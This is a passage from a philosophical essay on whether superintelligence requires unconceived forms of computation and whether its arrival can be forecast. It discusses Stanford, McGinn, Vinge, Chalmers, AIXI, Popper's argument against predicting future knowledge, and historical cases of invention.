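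Magnus questions whether the overlooked theories had equal support. No measurement made in 1785 could have ruled out Einstein's special relativity, but physicists then had no reason to take it seriously. Chakravartty (2007), in *What you don’t know can’t hurt you*, accepts that scientists overlook alternatives but denies that this does much damage. Successive physicists held very different theories of the electron, but all believed in negative charge, which they could manipulate in experiments. He expects such well-tested parts of a theory to survive when the theory changes.

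Stanford's argument makes it likely that there are good AI methods nobody has thought of, but it doesn't support the idea that superintelligence needs one of them. Unlike conflicting theories, which can't both be true, different methods can both work, as propellers and jet engines do. Anyone who says that a new kind of computation is necessary is also reasoning by elimination. They conclude that the answer must be radically different because the known methods fall short, but they leave out improvements to the present methods that nobody has thought of yet. In 2023, after four years of failures on Chollet's puzzles, a critic could easily have concluded that language models would never solve them, but models trained in a new way solved most of them in 2024.

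Chakravartty's point also applies to AI. The transformer was a new design, but it still used artificial neurons, the established way of training them and the same chips. Its successor might also keep much of the existing technology, in which case work on today's systems would not be wasted, even if the new idea came as a complete surprise.

A further objection to Stanford is that he never says exactly which alternatives count. *A conceptual problem for Stanford’s New Induction* raises it about scientific theories, and it is at least as serious for AI. If any improved algorithm counts as an unconceived alternative, there are certainly many, but that is no reason to expect a long delay.

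### Ideas nobody could have

The philosopher Colin McGinn argued in 1989 that some truths may be permanently beyond human minds. He called a mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts could never lead it to grasp that property. A monkey is closed to the idea of an electron, and there is no obvious reason to think that people can grasp every property.

McGinn's own example was whatever property of the brain makes it conscious. People know consciousness by introspection and brain cells by observation, and neither method reveals what the other does. He thought that no concept built from either source would explain the connection between the two, although he considered the connection itself entirely natural.

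Daniel Dennett objected that the monkey can't understand the question about electrons either, whereas people can at least ask how the brain produces consciousness. Deutsch goes further, holding that people can understand anything that anyone can explain, given enough time and something to write on. His argument rests on universality, meaning that a person with a pencil can carry out any program a computer can. That is true, but following every step of a program doesn't guarantee understanding the whole. A language model with 100 billion parameters needs roughly 200 billion arithmetic operations to produce one token. At one operation a second, a person would need more than 6,000 years to do them, and might still have no idea why the model produced that token.

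Even if McGinn was right, his argument gives little support to the view that the singularity is far off. He was writing about consciousness, and a machine might be able to design better machines without it. Also, on his view, human brains already have the property that nobody can grasp, and ordinary biological development produces it in every healthy child. So something could be made even if people could not understand it.

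Vinge (1993) uses a comparison with animals to illustrate a machine beyond human understanding. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, an online copy of *The Coming Technological Singularity*, he imagines a dog's mind running at very high speed and doubts that a thousand years of "doggy living" would produce any human insight. He calls a human-like mind that only runs faster "weakly superhuman". A strongly superhuman mind would differ from ours in kind, as ours does from the dog's, and he finds it hard to say what that would be like.

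Vinge's dog example is a good reason to doubt that speed alone is enough, though he added that a cleverly rewired dog mind might do better. But dogs did not make people, so the comparison doesn't show whether the makers of a mind have to understand it. Our ape-like ancestors are a closer comparison. They produced people over many generations by having children, without knowing they were doing so.

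Vinge thought that what came after the singularity would be incomprehensible, but the routes he described to it were quite ordinary: more powerful computers, large networks, closer links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the human brain. He thought that strengthening human intelligence with computers was probably easier than building an AI from scratch, because people could do it without "figuring out first what we really are". Some of the projects he suggested were modest, such as letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments.

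Allen and Greaves, who rejected the forecast, described it in the same order. In their opening, which *The Singularity and the economy* (2011) reproduces, the machines are built first, and people then cannot guess what life would be like because the machines are so intelligent. Kurzweil's claim is milder. He compares the singularity to the edge of a black hole, and says in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (2006) that seeing past it is difficult but not impossible. None of these writers says that reaching the singularity requires an idea people cannot conceive.

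Someone could still insist that the first machine in the chain must work on principles that humans can never understand. People would then have to find it by trial and error or get other machines to find it, and whether that is possible depends on how much builders need to understand.

### Building without understanding

Allen and Greaves believed that nobody could write the software for a singularity without a deep scientific understanding of cognition. They compared the brain to a bird. Even with a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy, you could not simulate its flight without also knowing how the parts work together. They expected a long wait mainly because of what they called the "complexity brake". As *Existential risk from AI* quotes them, the deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become, so progress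 slows.

A calculation by the neuroscientist Christof Koch makes the brake look very strong. Koch counted the ways a system's components might group together and interact, then estimated how long it would take to work through them all if computers kept improving at their usual rate. For the 2 million neurons he assigned to the visual cortex, Scientific American's *Modular complexity, and reverse engineering the brain* gives a figure of about 10 million years.

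That figure assumes that every possible grouping might matter. Ten components can be divided into groups in 115,975 ways. If they form two separate modules of five, each module has only 52 possible groupings, which leaves 104 to check. Brains have partly separate modules, and scientists seldom need to examine every interaction. For example, they can work out the pressure in a tyre without tracking individual air molecules.

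In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen seemed not to have read his 2005 book. His main argument was that the brain's design cannot be more complicated than the genome that produces it. He estimated that the human genome compresses to about 50 million bytes and that about half of that, less than the size of many phone apps, concerns the brain. Much of the brain's apparent complexity would then come from repeated patterns and from learning.

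Kurzweil is right that the genome limits the amount of design information, but a short description can still be very hard to understand. A program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture takes only a few lines, yet mathematicians still don't know whether it would ever stop. Kurzweil's figure also leaves out the information that living cells contribute when they read the genome.

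*The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (Cannon, 2011) replies more directly that nobody has to understand the brain to copy it. It argues that if scanners keep improving, people will eventually be able to record a brain in enough detail to run it on a computer, and the copy will think whether or not anyone knows how. Allen and Greaves had partly anticipated this. According to AI Impacts' summary of their view, a scan must be supplemented with knowledge of how each part behaves, and this knowledge is growing slowly. Research on the roundworm *C. elegans* supports them. Biologists published a nearly complete wiring diagram of its 302 neurons in 1986, but for decades afterwards nobody could reliably predict the worm's behaviour from it. Copying a brain therefore requires a good understanding of how neurons behave, though perhaps not of how thought works.

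The steam engine shows that a technology can work before anyone has the theory that explains it. Thomas Newcomen built a working engine in 1712, and James Watt greatly improved it in the 1760s, but physicists did not state the laws of thermodynamics, which explain how such engines turn heat into work, until the 1850s. Newcomen and Watt relied on careful measurement and more limited knowledge. Newcomen used earlier discoveries about air pressure, and Watt measured how much steam a model engine used and found that the engine wasted most of it reheating the cylinder. Genewein and colleagues think that superintelligence might follow the same order, with practical systems arriving before anyone has unified the theory behind them.

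Evolution is a more extreme case, since it produced human brains without any understanding of how they work. This shows that understanding isn't strictly necessary, but it is weaker evidence about how long a search without it would take. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years and an enormous number of animals. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2012 that the example may also make blind search look more effective than it is, because even if intelligence evolved on only one planet in a trillion, everyone wondering about it would live on one of those planets.

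Deep learning is much better evidence, because people developed it within a few decades. Its engineers worked from measured errors, much as Watt worked from measurements of steam. Researchers still have no agreed theory of intelligence, but AI systems now write most of the code at leading labs and have solved famous open problems in mathematics. In 2016 Engadget's *We don't understand AI because we don't understand intelligence* had predicted that gaps in neuroscience, psychology and philosophy would surely slow AI down, repeating Allen's view that advanced software needs "a prior scientific understanding" of human cognition.

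A defender of the complexity brake can reply that these systems are not yet AGI, and that whatever they still lack will need the theory. That could be true, but Allen and Greaves did not limit their claim to some last remaining ability. Anyone who does so now should say which ability it is and why it differs from those engineers have already produced without a theory. AI Impacts raised a related objection to the original article, arguing that a merely qualitative judgement that progress is slow cannot show that it will fail to reach a particular point by a particular date.

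Building without understanding also makes surprises more likely. Engineers with no theory of what a system will be able to do have to train it to find out. They may wait years for an ability they expected soon, and they may also get one they did not expect.

### From human level to superintelligence

Even if people reach AGI by familiar means, going further might require an idea that nobody has had. Chalmers gave an argument against this in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He wrote "AI" for a machine of human level, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument for the step from AI to AI+ is short:

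1. If people create AI, they will do it by an extendible method, meaning one that they can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems.
2. If the method is extendible, people will be able to extend it soon afterwards.
3. Extending it will produce AI+.

The argument depends mostly on the first premise. Some methods are not extendible. Parents regularly produce human-level intelligence, but they can't produce a far more intelligent child by trying harder. Chalmers thought that copying a brain might not be extendible either, because a perfect copy is only as intelligent as the original and its maker may not know what to change. He considered machine learning a much better candidate, since people can improve the learning algorithm or run it longer.

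This makes the difference between copying a brain and training a network important. Neither requires understanding thought, but copying a brain, Cannon's route, might stop at human level, apart from gains in speed and numbers. With training, engineers can increase the data, computing power and practice, among other things. They can extend the method without knowing why it works, as long as they can measure whether the result is better.

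One objection is that a model trained to predict human writing might level off near the ability of the people who wrote it. This seems right for pure imitation, but training by reward lacks this ceiling, as AlphaZero showed in chess and Go. Chalmers's word "easily" is more doubtful, because a method may be extendible in principle and still become too expensive to extend very far. His premise therefore doesn't guarantee superintelligence, but it does mean that one good method could be enough for both steps. If human-level AI arrives through training, we have no particular reason to expect that going further will require a second, inconceivable idea.

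### What people can know about an unknown machine

In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot worked out a limit on every possible heat engine. An engine that takes in heat at 500 kelvin (227 °C) and gives it off at 300 kelvin (27 °C) can turn at most 1 − 300/500, or 40 per cent, of that heat into work. The limit also applies to petrol engines and gas turbines, which nobody had yet built, because Carnot's reasoning did not depend on how the engine worked. He reached this result with a partly mistaken theory that treated heat as a kind of fluid.

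Computers have similar limits. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least *kT* ln 2 of energy as heat, where *T* is the temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a data centre that uses a gigawatt can erase at most about 3.5 × 10²⁹ bits a second, whatever chips it uses. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, uses roughly 250 million times as much energy per arithmetic operation as the minimum for erasing one bit. An operation involves many bits, so the room for improvement is smaller than that, but still large. A computer that never erased anything could in principle avoid the limit, though it would have to keep or undo all its intermediate results.

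The speed of light is another limit. A signal needs at least 0.04 seconds to cross a distance equal to the Earth's diameter. A mind that size could think a great deal within each of its parts, but it could not combine information from all of them more than about 24 times a second. Genewein and colleagues also list limits on how much information a region of space can hold, how quickly experiments that nobody can simulate can be run, and how fast anyone can build things.

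Mathematics can set limits on intelligence itself. AIXI, the ideal agent that considers every computable world, has the highest possible value of a measure that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, and the sum covers every computable world μ. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that world, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the world. A world with a 10-bit description therefore gets a weight of about one in a thousand, and one with a 20-bit description about one in a million. Other agents may do better than AIXI in particular worlds, but none has a higher weighted total.

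A simplified version of AIXI's prediction method shows how to prove such things. Suppose an unknown program generates a series of yes-or-no events. The predictor starts with all possible programs, weighted so that shorter ones count for more and the total is at most 1. For each event, it gives the answer that has the most weight behind it. When it is wrong, it discards the programs that gave that answer, which removes at least half the remaining weight. After *m* mistakes, at most 2^(−m) is left. The true program is never wrong, so its weight always remains. That weight is 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the program's shortest description, so *m* can't be greater than K. If K is 1,000, the predictor will make at most 1,000 mistakes, even if the series goes on forever.

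The upper bound on the Legg–Hutter score covers machines nobody has conceived, since the proof does not depend on what is inside them. The proof does require the world to be computable, which Penrose would dispute. A high average score across all computable worlds may also have little to do with being useful in this one. Simple approximations of AIXI need rapidly growing amounts of computing power for each small improvement.

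Genewein and colleagues also use the theory to defend present methods. Training a large model to predict text can be seen as a limited version of AIXI's prediction, and adding planning brings it closer to the full agent. They take this as some reason to think that the current paradigm could reach superintelligence without a fundamental theoretical obstacle, though they call the arguments neither complete nor conclusive. Legg and Hutter co-wrote the report, so their confidence in the framework is unsurprising. The resemblance is real, but today's models did not come from the theory, and engineers cannot use it to work out how much computing power a good enough approximation would need.

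Genewein and colleagues admit that these limits don't settle whether a superintelligence could cure ageing, for example. The limits don't give a date either. Carnot's formula applied to the diesel engine seventy years before Rudolf Diesel built one, but nobody in 1824 could have used it to predict when that would happen.

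## Whether future discoveries can be predicted

Step 4 of the argument is that nobody can forecast when the singularity will arrive, because nobody can yet conceive of the computation it needs. The philosopher Karl Popper tried to prove something very similar in the 1950s, and people who reject singularity forecasts still rely on his reasoning.

### Popper's five statements

Popper came from Vienna, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Germany's annexation of Austria in 1938 turned him towards social and political philosophy. His target was "historicism", by which he meant the belief that social scientists can predict the course of history by discovering its laws or trends. His main example was the Marxist doctrine that the end of capitalism is inevitable. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argued that such predictions are impossible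 "for strictly logical reasons":

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no science of history that makes predictions as theoretical physics does.
5. So the main aim of historicism is misconceived.

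Popper accepted that some social predictions are possible. Economists, for example, can predict what will happen under certain conditions. His argument applies to historical developments only to the extent that new knowledge influences them. It applies to the singularity because the singularity would require new knowledge.

The argument depends mostly on its second statement. Popper found this statement convincing in itself: if knowledge really grows, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". *Can we predict the future course of history?* uses the internet as an example. If someone in 1957 had known clearly what the internet would be and how it would work, the internet would have been part of the knowledge of 1957.

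Popper accepted that this short argument was not a proof. He gave the proof in *The Open Universe*, which he wrote in the 1950s but did not publish until 1982. Vaden Masrani, who defends Popper in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, notes that Popper credited the technique to a personal communication from Alan Turing around 1950.

### Why no machine can always predict itself

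The proof is about a predictor, either a scientist or a calculating machine, that tries to predict its own future results. Popper gives it every advantage. It knows all the laws of physics and never makes a mistake in logic or arithmetic. But it is also a physical object, so it needs time to work. In outline, the proof goes like this:

1. Suppose that a machine sets out in the morning to predict everything it will have worked out by noon.
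2. What it will have worked out by noon depends on every step it takes before then, including the steps it takes to make this prediction.
3. To get the prediction right, it must therefore work through its own calculation in advance.
4. Before it can do so, it has to describe its own starting state, which takes time. It is now behind, and it cannot catch up by going through its own steps at its own speed.
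5. It therefore finishes after noon, when the result is no longer a prediction.
6. A second machine could predict the first one's results as long as the two were separate. But once the first machine learns the prediction, its behaviour depends on what the second machine did. The two then form a single system, which has the same problem.

Popper extended this argument to societies. He treated scientists who share their results as a network of connected predictors, and concluded that no society can scientifically predict its own future knowledge.

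The fourth step doesn't hold in every case, because a machine can sometimes take a shortcut. If it is about to add the whole numbers from 1 to a million, one at a time, it can use the formula n(n + 1)/2 to predict that it will get 500,000,500,000. A general proof therefore needs a case in which no shortcut could help.

Takács's *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will* describes a prediction that must fail. A superintelligent predictor with unlimited computing power faces a box with a red bulb and a blue bulb, one of which will light at noon. At 11:59 the predictor must press a red or a blue button to record its prediction, but a simple circuit in the box detects which button it pressed and lights the other bulb. The prediction is wrong either way, even though the predictor knows exactly how the box works, including the circuit, and everything in the box follows fixed laws.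 The proof that no program can solve the halting problem uses the same trick, with a program D that does the opposite of whatever H, the supposed solver, reports.

A predictor could avoid the circuit by keeping its prediction secret. Takács replies that nobody can hide a prediction about herself from herself, and that learning it changes her brain, so the prediction may no longer be correct. That is true, but the prediction often stays correct despite the change. For example, someone who predicts that she will have coffee with her breakfast usually does.

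The physicist David Wolpert proved a more general result in *On the Computational Capabilities of Physical Systems*. No computer inside a universe can correctly predict every future event in it, provided that the universe could also contain a second computer as powerful as the first. This is true even if the computer is infinitely fast, can do things no Turing machine can, or starts out with the right answer in its input. It also applies to a "computer" that includes people. Wolpert remarks that even if Penrose were right about quantum gravity and the mind, human intelligence would still be certain to be wrong sometimes.

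Scientific American compares the proof to a liar paradox put to Laplace's demon, an imaginary being that knows the position and speed of every particle. For example, someone could ask the demon, "Will you answer 'no' to this question?" If it says "yes", it is wrong because it didn't answer "no". If it says "no", it is wrong because it did.

These results are sound, but they show only that every predictor must fail at something. Astronomers' computers are inside the universe, yet they predict eclipses centuries ahead. Popper argued only that nobody inside the world can *completely* predict the growth of knowledge, according to *Karl R. Popper's Refutation of Scientific Determinism* (1999). The biologist John Maynard Smith, reviewing Popper's *The Open Universe* in the London Review of Books, found it reasonable that no calculator can predict its own future "with certainty".

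*knocking down straw man* (2023), a less friendly review of the same book, complains that Popper defined determinism so strictly that nothing could satisfy it. The reviewer's example is the logistic map, a rule that produces each number in a series from the one before. In one version, a number x between 0 and 1 is followed by 4x(1 − x). The rule leaves nothing to chance, but a small error in the starting number roughly doubles at each step on average, so an error of one part in a billion ruins the prediction after about thirty steps. The reviewer says that even this rule is not deterministic by Popper's definition, and concludes that Popper refuted a position no serious person holds. That is unfair to Popper's argument with Marxists, some of whom did claim to know where history was going. But it is a reasonable objection to using the proof against someone who says that AGI will probably arrive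 by 2035, since hardly anyone who forecasts AI claims to be certain or complete.

Forecasts can still affect what they predict, which Popper called the Oedipus effect. A forecast that AGI is near may attract investment and bring it nearer. But forecasters can allow for this. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, showed that a published prediction can be correct even if people react to it, as long as the outcome stays within fixed limits and changes smoothly with the prediction. Suppose that publishing a forecast of T years causes AGI to arrive after 5 + T/2 years. A forecast of 20 years would be wrong, because AGI would arrive after 15, but a forecast of 10 years would be correct. Takács's circuit makes every prediction wrong because it can only switch abruptly between two outcomes.

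### MacIntyre's wheel

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre gave a simpler version of the argument in *After Virtue* (1981). In his example, a man in the Old Stone Age predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years, and his companion asks what a wheel is. The man describes the rim, the spokes and the hub, then realises that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because he has just done so. MacIntyre concludes that nobody can predict the invention of a radically new concept, because predicting it requires explaining the concept.

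This argument is hard to dispute if the prediction has to include a full description. But describing a concept is often only a small part of inventing something. The man in the story still has to make a wheel that turns freely on its axle and doesn't break. Similarly, AI methods such as LeCun's and Sutton's have been published but have not yet replaced language models. Someone can predict that a known idea will be made to work without first getting it to work.

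MacIntyre's argument also doesn't rule out a vaguer prediction. The man could have said that someone would find an easier way to move heavy loads, and he would have been right without inventing anything.

### Whether the key premise is true by definition

David Gordon criticizes Popper's second statement in Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History*. He argues that much of what people will know in a hundred years is what they know now, such as the laws of arithmetic, so in one sense future knowledge is easy to predict. Popper would reply that he meant only knowledge that nobody has yet. Gordon says this would make the statement true by definition, because a discovery that someone predicted successfully would no longer count as future knowledge.

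Gordon compares this to a professor telling a class that they won't know the answers to some exam questions, because nobody can know the answers to questions they don't know the answers to. The professor's reason is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions. Similarly, Popper's definition doesn't show that people will ever discover anything we can't predict now.

This is a good objection to Popper's claim to have a purely logical proof, but he can easily repair the argument by adding the premise that people will go on making discoveries nobody has anticipated. History supports this premise very strongly, and Gordon says he would bet on it. His second objection is more serious. Even if some of the future is unknowable, other parts may not be, and a Marxist could claim that the end of capitalism is knowable. A critic who applies Popper's argument to the date of the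 singularity therefore has to show that the date is unknowable.

### Knowing that a discovery is coming

Popper's argument is strongest against predictions of what will be discovered. People who forecast the singularity usually want to know when it will happen and what effects it will have, which are different questions from what discoveries would lead to it.

The eclipse of 29 May 1919 shows the difference between predicting what a discovery will be and predicting when it will come. Einstein's theory implied that the sun's gravity would bend passing starlight by about 1.75 seconds of arc, while a calculation based on Newton's theory gave about half as much. Astronomers could measure the bending only during a total eclipse. They knew the question, the possible answers and the date of the eclipse, so they knew roughly when they would have the result, but they could not "anticipate", to use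 Popper's word, what it would be.

The eclipse is an easy case, because astronomers already had the method and the laws of motion fixed the date. Television is a harder case, because, as Gordon mentions, people predicted it at the beginning of the twentieth century without knowing how to make it. The engineer Alan Campbell Swinton, for example, proposed in a 1908 letter to *Nature* that a beam of electrons could scan the picture in both the transmitter and the receiver. He said the main difficulty was the transmitter, and that perhaps no known effect of light on electricity would be good enough. He thought television would become possible if someone discovered a suitable one. Engineers developed practical electronic cameras in the 1930s.

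Campbell Swinton's prediction was conditional, so Popper had no reason to object to it. Campbell Swinton also described what the missing discovery would have to do, but not how it would work. Many claims about AI have the same form. For example, someone can say that AGI needs a way for models to keep learning after their release without knowing how that method will work.

A forecaster can foresee how an invention will work and what it will be used for, yet be wrong about when it will arrive, as happened with powered flight. In 1809 George Cayley, an English landowner and engineer, described the problem as making a surface support a weight by applying power against the resistance of the air. He understood that a machine could have fixed wings for lift and a separate source of thrust, and that it needed an engine much lighter for its power than the steam engines of his day. He was confident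 that people would soon travel by air at between 20 and 100 miles an hour. The Wright brothers flew 94 years later, in 1903, with a light petrol engine and at a speed within his range. Cayley also did not foresee their method of controlling the aircraft by twisting its wings.

The chemist Dmitri Mendeleev came closest to predicting the content of discoveries. He arranged the known elements by atomic weight so that similar ones fell into groups, left gaps where the pattern seemed to require an element, and worked out the missing elements' properties from their neighbours. In 1871 he predicted that one of them would have an atomic weight of about 72 and a density of about 5.5 grams per cubic centimetre. Clemens Winkler discovered it in 1886 and named it germanium. Its atomic weight is 72.6 and its density is 5.3. When Paul-Émile Lecoq de Boisbaudran discovered gallium, another of the missing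 elements, he measured its density as 4.7. Mendeleev told him that it should be about 5.9 and that his sample must be impure. Lecoq purified it, measured again and got 5.9.

Popper could say that Mendeleev's predictions were already knowledge in 1871, because they followed from a regularity he had found. This answer is consistent, but it strengthens Gordon's objection, because it counts even a detailed and successful forecast of a discovery as present knowledge. MacIntyre has a better answer, which is that predicting germanium required only the existing concept of an element. But Mendeleev had left no gaps for the noble gases, which form their own group. When Lord Rayleigh and William Ramsay announced the discovery of argon in the 1890s, Mendeleev suspected that it was a form of nitrogen.

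Researchers can say quite a lot about the missing AI method if, like germanium, it belongs in a gap they have already identified. If nobody has left a space for it, as with argon, they can't describe the method itself, though they may still be able to say what it will make possible. Anyone who claims that the singularity needs an unconceived kind of computation has already described that computation by what it would make possible, which is machines that far surpass people.

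Not knowing the content of a discovery makes it much harder to predict its date. When the United States decided in 1961 to land people on the moon, engineers could list most of what they had to build, so they could roughly estimate how long it would take. Nobody can make such a list for a method they can't describe. Step 4 is therefore a good reason to be much less sure of the date, but it doesn't logically follow that we should have no opinion about it.

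### Climate forecasts, laws and trends

Max Daniel, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, raised a practical objection to Popper's argument. The climate in 2100 will also depend on future knowledge that Popper would count as unpredictable, including better batteries, cheaper renewable energy and perhaps ways to remove carbon dioxide from the air. Yet few people conclude that climate forecasts are worthless and that governments should do nothing. Daniel grants that the arrival of transformative AI may be harder to predict than the climate, but considers this a difference of degree. He suggests that AI forecasts, like climate forecasts, can be conditional. For example, people can work out when a given amount of money will buy as much computing power as a brain has, assuming the price keeps falling at the current rate.

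Masrani replies that the two kinds of forecast are fundamentally different, because one uses laws and the other only trends. Laws of physics hold everywhere and always, so astronomers can use the law of gravity to predict that Halley's Comet will return in 2061. But a trend can stop, which is why nobody would expect a child who grew a foot in each of her first two years to be fifty feet tall at fifty. Popper considered confusing trends with laws the central mistake of historicism. He said that historicists can't imagine the conditions under which their favourite trend would disappear.

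Perone (2017), in *The same old historicism, now on AI*, makes a similar complaint about Kurzweil, whose "law of accelerating returns" is a trend rather than a law. Perone objects to people presenting Kurzweil's predictions as science, not to the predictions themselves. This objection seems right. No law requires computing to keep improving at the same rate, and Kurzweil generalises from a few past cases when he expects a new paradigm always to replace the old one in time.

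Masrani's distinction is important, but it doesn't separate climate from AI as neatly as he suggests. A climate forecast has two parts. One comes from physics: each doubling of the carbon dioxide in the air eventually warms the planet by about 3 °C. Since the level before industrialisation was about 280 parts per million, a level of C gives a warming of roughly

3 × log₂(C/280) °C.

The other part is C itself, which depends on what people invent, buy and vote for. If C reached 560 parts per million, the formula would give 3 °C of warming, and if it reached 840, about 4.8 °C. The physics doesn't determine which level will be reached. Climate scientists therefore give separate forecasts for different levels of emissions, which are conditional predictions of the kind Popper accepted.

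Masrani's own evidence also suggests that forecasts about climate and AI differ in degree. He relies on the statistician Nate Silver, who reports a 2008 survey of climate scientists in which 94 per cent agreed that the climate was changing, but only 19 per cent thought that computer models did a good job of predicting sea levels fifty years ahead. If some climate forecasts are nearly certain and others quite doubtful, forecasts about AI could be on the same scale but more doubtful still.

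Masrani is right, though, that forecasters of AI lack anything as good as the physical half of a climate forecast. They can write "if computing power grows tenfold a year", but they have no law for how much computing power AGI needs. The scaling laws for language models come closest, but they don't predict abilities, and nobody has derived them from anything as basic as the greenhouse effect. A conditional forecast about AI can therefore meet Popper's standards and still be much less reliable than one about the climate.

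Popper accepted that people can sometimes explain a trend by the conditions that sustain it, and can then expect it to continue as long as those conditions last. Masrani says he objects only to extending trends arbitrarily far. Both views allow forecasts a few years ahead by people who can say what would make the trend stop.

### Prediction and prophecy

People who share Popper's doubts often separate prediction from prophecy, but they define the two differently. *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes the historian Peter Turchin, who calls any unconditional statement about the future a prophecy and says that scientific predictions serve to test theories. By this standard, "AGI will arrive in 2030" is a prophecy regardless of the evidence for it.

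In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), David Deutsch distinguishes prediction, which follows from a good explanation, from prophecy, which claims knowledge that nobody can have yet. The return of Halley's Comet can be predicted from the theory of gravity, but a detailed description of the technology of 2200 is prophecy because it depends on ideas that people have not yet had. Deutsch observes that people in 1900 did not think of nuclear power or the internet at all, even as unlikely possibilities.

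Deutsch thinks that this usually makes prophecies too gloomy. People can often see a problem coming, but they leave out the solution because it depends on an idea no one has had yet. *David Deutsch on How To Think About The Future*, a commentary on one of his talks, notes that by this reasoning a forecast built from today's ideas can underestimate progress. It adds that Deutsch seems to make the same mistake later in the talk, when he describes future technology in detail. If AI researchers count only the methods they already know, their forecasts would be too late, because any better method would bring the date forward. An unforeseen obstacle would have the opposite effect, so the bias isn't certain, but ignorance of future ideas is at least as good a reason to expect AI to arrive sooner than forecast as later.

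Deutsch's distinction also depends on how one judges explanations. He would say that scaling laws explain nothing about general intelligence, so a date based on them is a prophecy. Amodei and others who expect scaling to be enough believe they have an explanation, though an incomplete one. The two sides therefore disagree about whether there is an adequate explanation, and the distinction can't settle that.

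Popper contrasted prophecy with what he called technological prediction. A warning that a typhoon is coming is a prophecy in his sense, even if it is excellent science, because nobody can stop the typhoon. A technological prediction describes what people must do to get a certain result, such as building a shelter that will survive the typhoon.

*Historicism, Science Fiction, and the Singularity* places the singularity on the border between these two. Writers describe it as a product of human ingenuity, which makes it a matter of engineering. But they also describe it as the point where human reason reaches its permanent limits, and many of them treat it as the inevitable result of broad historical patterns, a view of history that Popper attacked. The paper also argues that anyone trying to imagine life among more intelligent machines should be even more sceptical than Popper about how well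 people can understand their own history.

The two halves of this description fit different periods. Until the first machine that can improve itself, people build the technology and can make technological predictions such as "a model trained in this way will be able to do that". Later events may well be impossible to predict, as Vinge argued. Step 4 is about when the first such machine will arrive, so it belongs to the earlier period, when prediction is difficult but not absurd. The paper's scepticism applies better to people who claim to know what a superintelligence would do in its first century.

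### "Not for a long time" is also a prediction

Anyone who uses Popper's argument to dismiss a forecast of 2030 must also dismiss a forecast of 2130. Masrani calls the sentence "we will have AGI in the next 50 years" completely nonsensical. If so, "we will not have AGI in the next 50 years" must be nonsensical too, because it depends on the same unknown discoveries.

Scriven, in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, observes that calling something impossible is also a prediction. He says people remember many such claims mainly for when they were disproved. He doesn't think making them is foolish, since a good theory should rule some things out. Thermodynamics, for example, rules out a heat engine more efficient than Carnot's limit. But nobody has a theory that rules out AGI by a particular year, so a sceptic who expects a long wait needs evidence, just as an enthusiast does.

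Popper himself was not always careful about predicting future knowledge. In *The Open Universe* he wrote that the origins of life and consciousness were beyond scientific understanding at present, "and perhaps for ever". Maynard Smith thought Popper was too ready to treat unsolved problems as insoluble, and hoped to live to see the origin of life explained. He died in 2004 without an answer, but that doesn't make Popper right. Popper's "perhaps for ever" was a guess, and his own argument gave him no special ability to make it.

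A sceptic might answer that "not soon" isn't a prediction but the default belief until somebody proves otherwise, because revolutionary discoveries are rare. But this extrapolates from the past, which is the method step 4 was supposed to discredit. If extrapolation is a good method, other people can use it too, and they may point to measurements that have been rising quickly. Whether the rarity of discoveries or the rise in these measurements is the better guide is a question about evidence.

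Imagination predicts discoveries no better than logic does. Perone quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who wrote in 2008 that being able to picture a future does not make it likely or even possible, and gave domed cities and jet-pack commuting as examples. People can also fail to picture what does happen, as people in 1900 did with the internet. Similarly, the forecasters who in mid-November 2026 expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis around 2035 could not have described one, but Alpöge and Claude had a proof a week later.

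## What the history of invention shows about surprise

Even if it is logically possible to forecast unknown inventions, the forecasts might still be worthless in practice. People have been predicting inventions for well over a century, so many old forecasts can now be checked. Historians have also studied where unforeseen inventions come from and how much warning people had.

### How historians explain radical inventions

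In *The Lever of Riches* (1990), the economic historian Joel Mokyr distinguished microinventions, which are small improvements to existing techniques, from macroinventions, which are radical new ideas without clear precedent. His examples of macroinventions include the hot-air balloon, which first carried people in 1783. He thought that prices and demand explain microinventions fairly well, but that macroinventions depend more on luck and on individual inventors. This supports step 4, because it means macroinventions follow no obvious timetable.

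But Mokyr's distinction is harder to apply to the present than to the past. The transformer looks like a macroinvention judged by its effects, but its designers built it from existing techniques, including attention. Mokyr also thought that most macroinventions need a long series of microinventions before they have much economic effect, and microinventions are more predictable.

Some radical changes in technology can be anticipated. Edward Constant, a historian of the jet engine, used the term "presumptive anomaly" for cases in which the existing technology still works well, but science implies that it will fail under future conditions or that something very different would work much better. In the late 1920s, propeller aircraft were improving quickly, but aerodynamic theory suggested that streamlined aircraft could approach the speed of sound and that propellers would work badly at such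 speeds.

The tips of a propeller move forwards with the aircraft while also rotating, so they travel faster than the aircraft does. Suppose an aircraft flies at 200 metres per second (about 450 miles an hour) and its propeller is 3.4 metres across and turns 1,400 times a minute. The tips move through the air at √(200² + 249²), or about 320 metres per second. At an altitude of 10 kilometres, sound travels at about 300 metres per second. Shock waves therefore form at the tips and waste much of the engine's power, even though the aircraft is flying well below the speed of sound.

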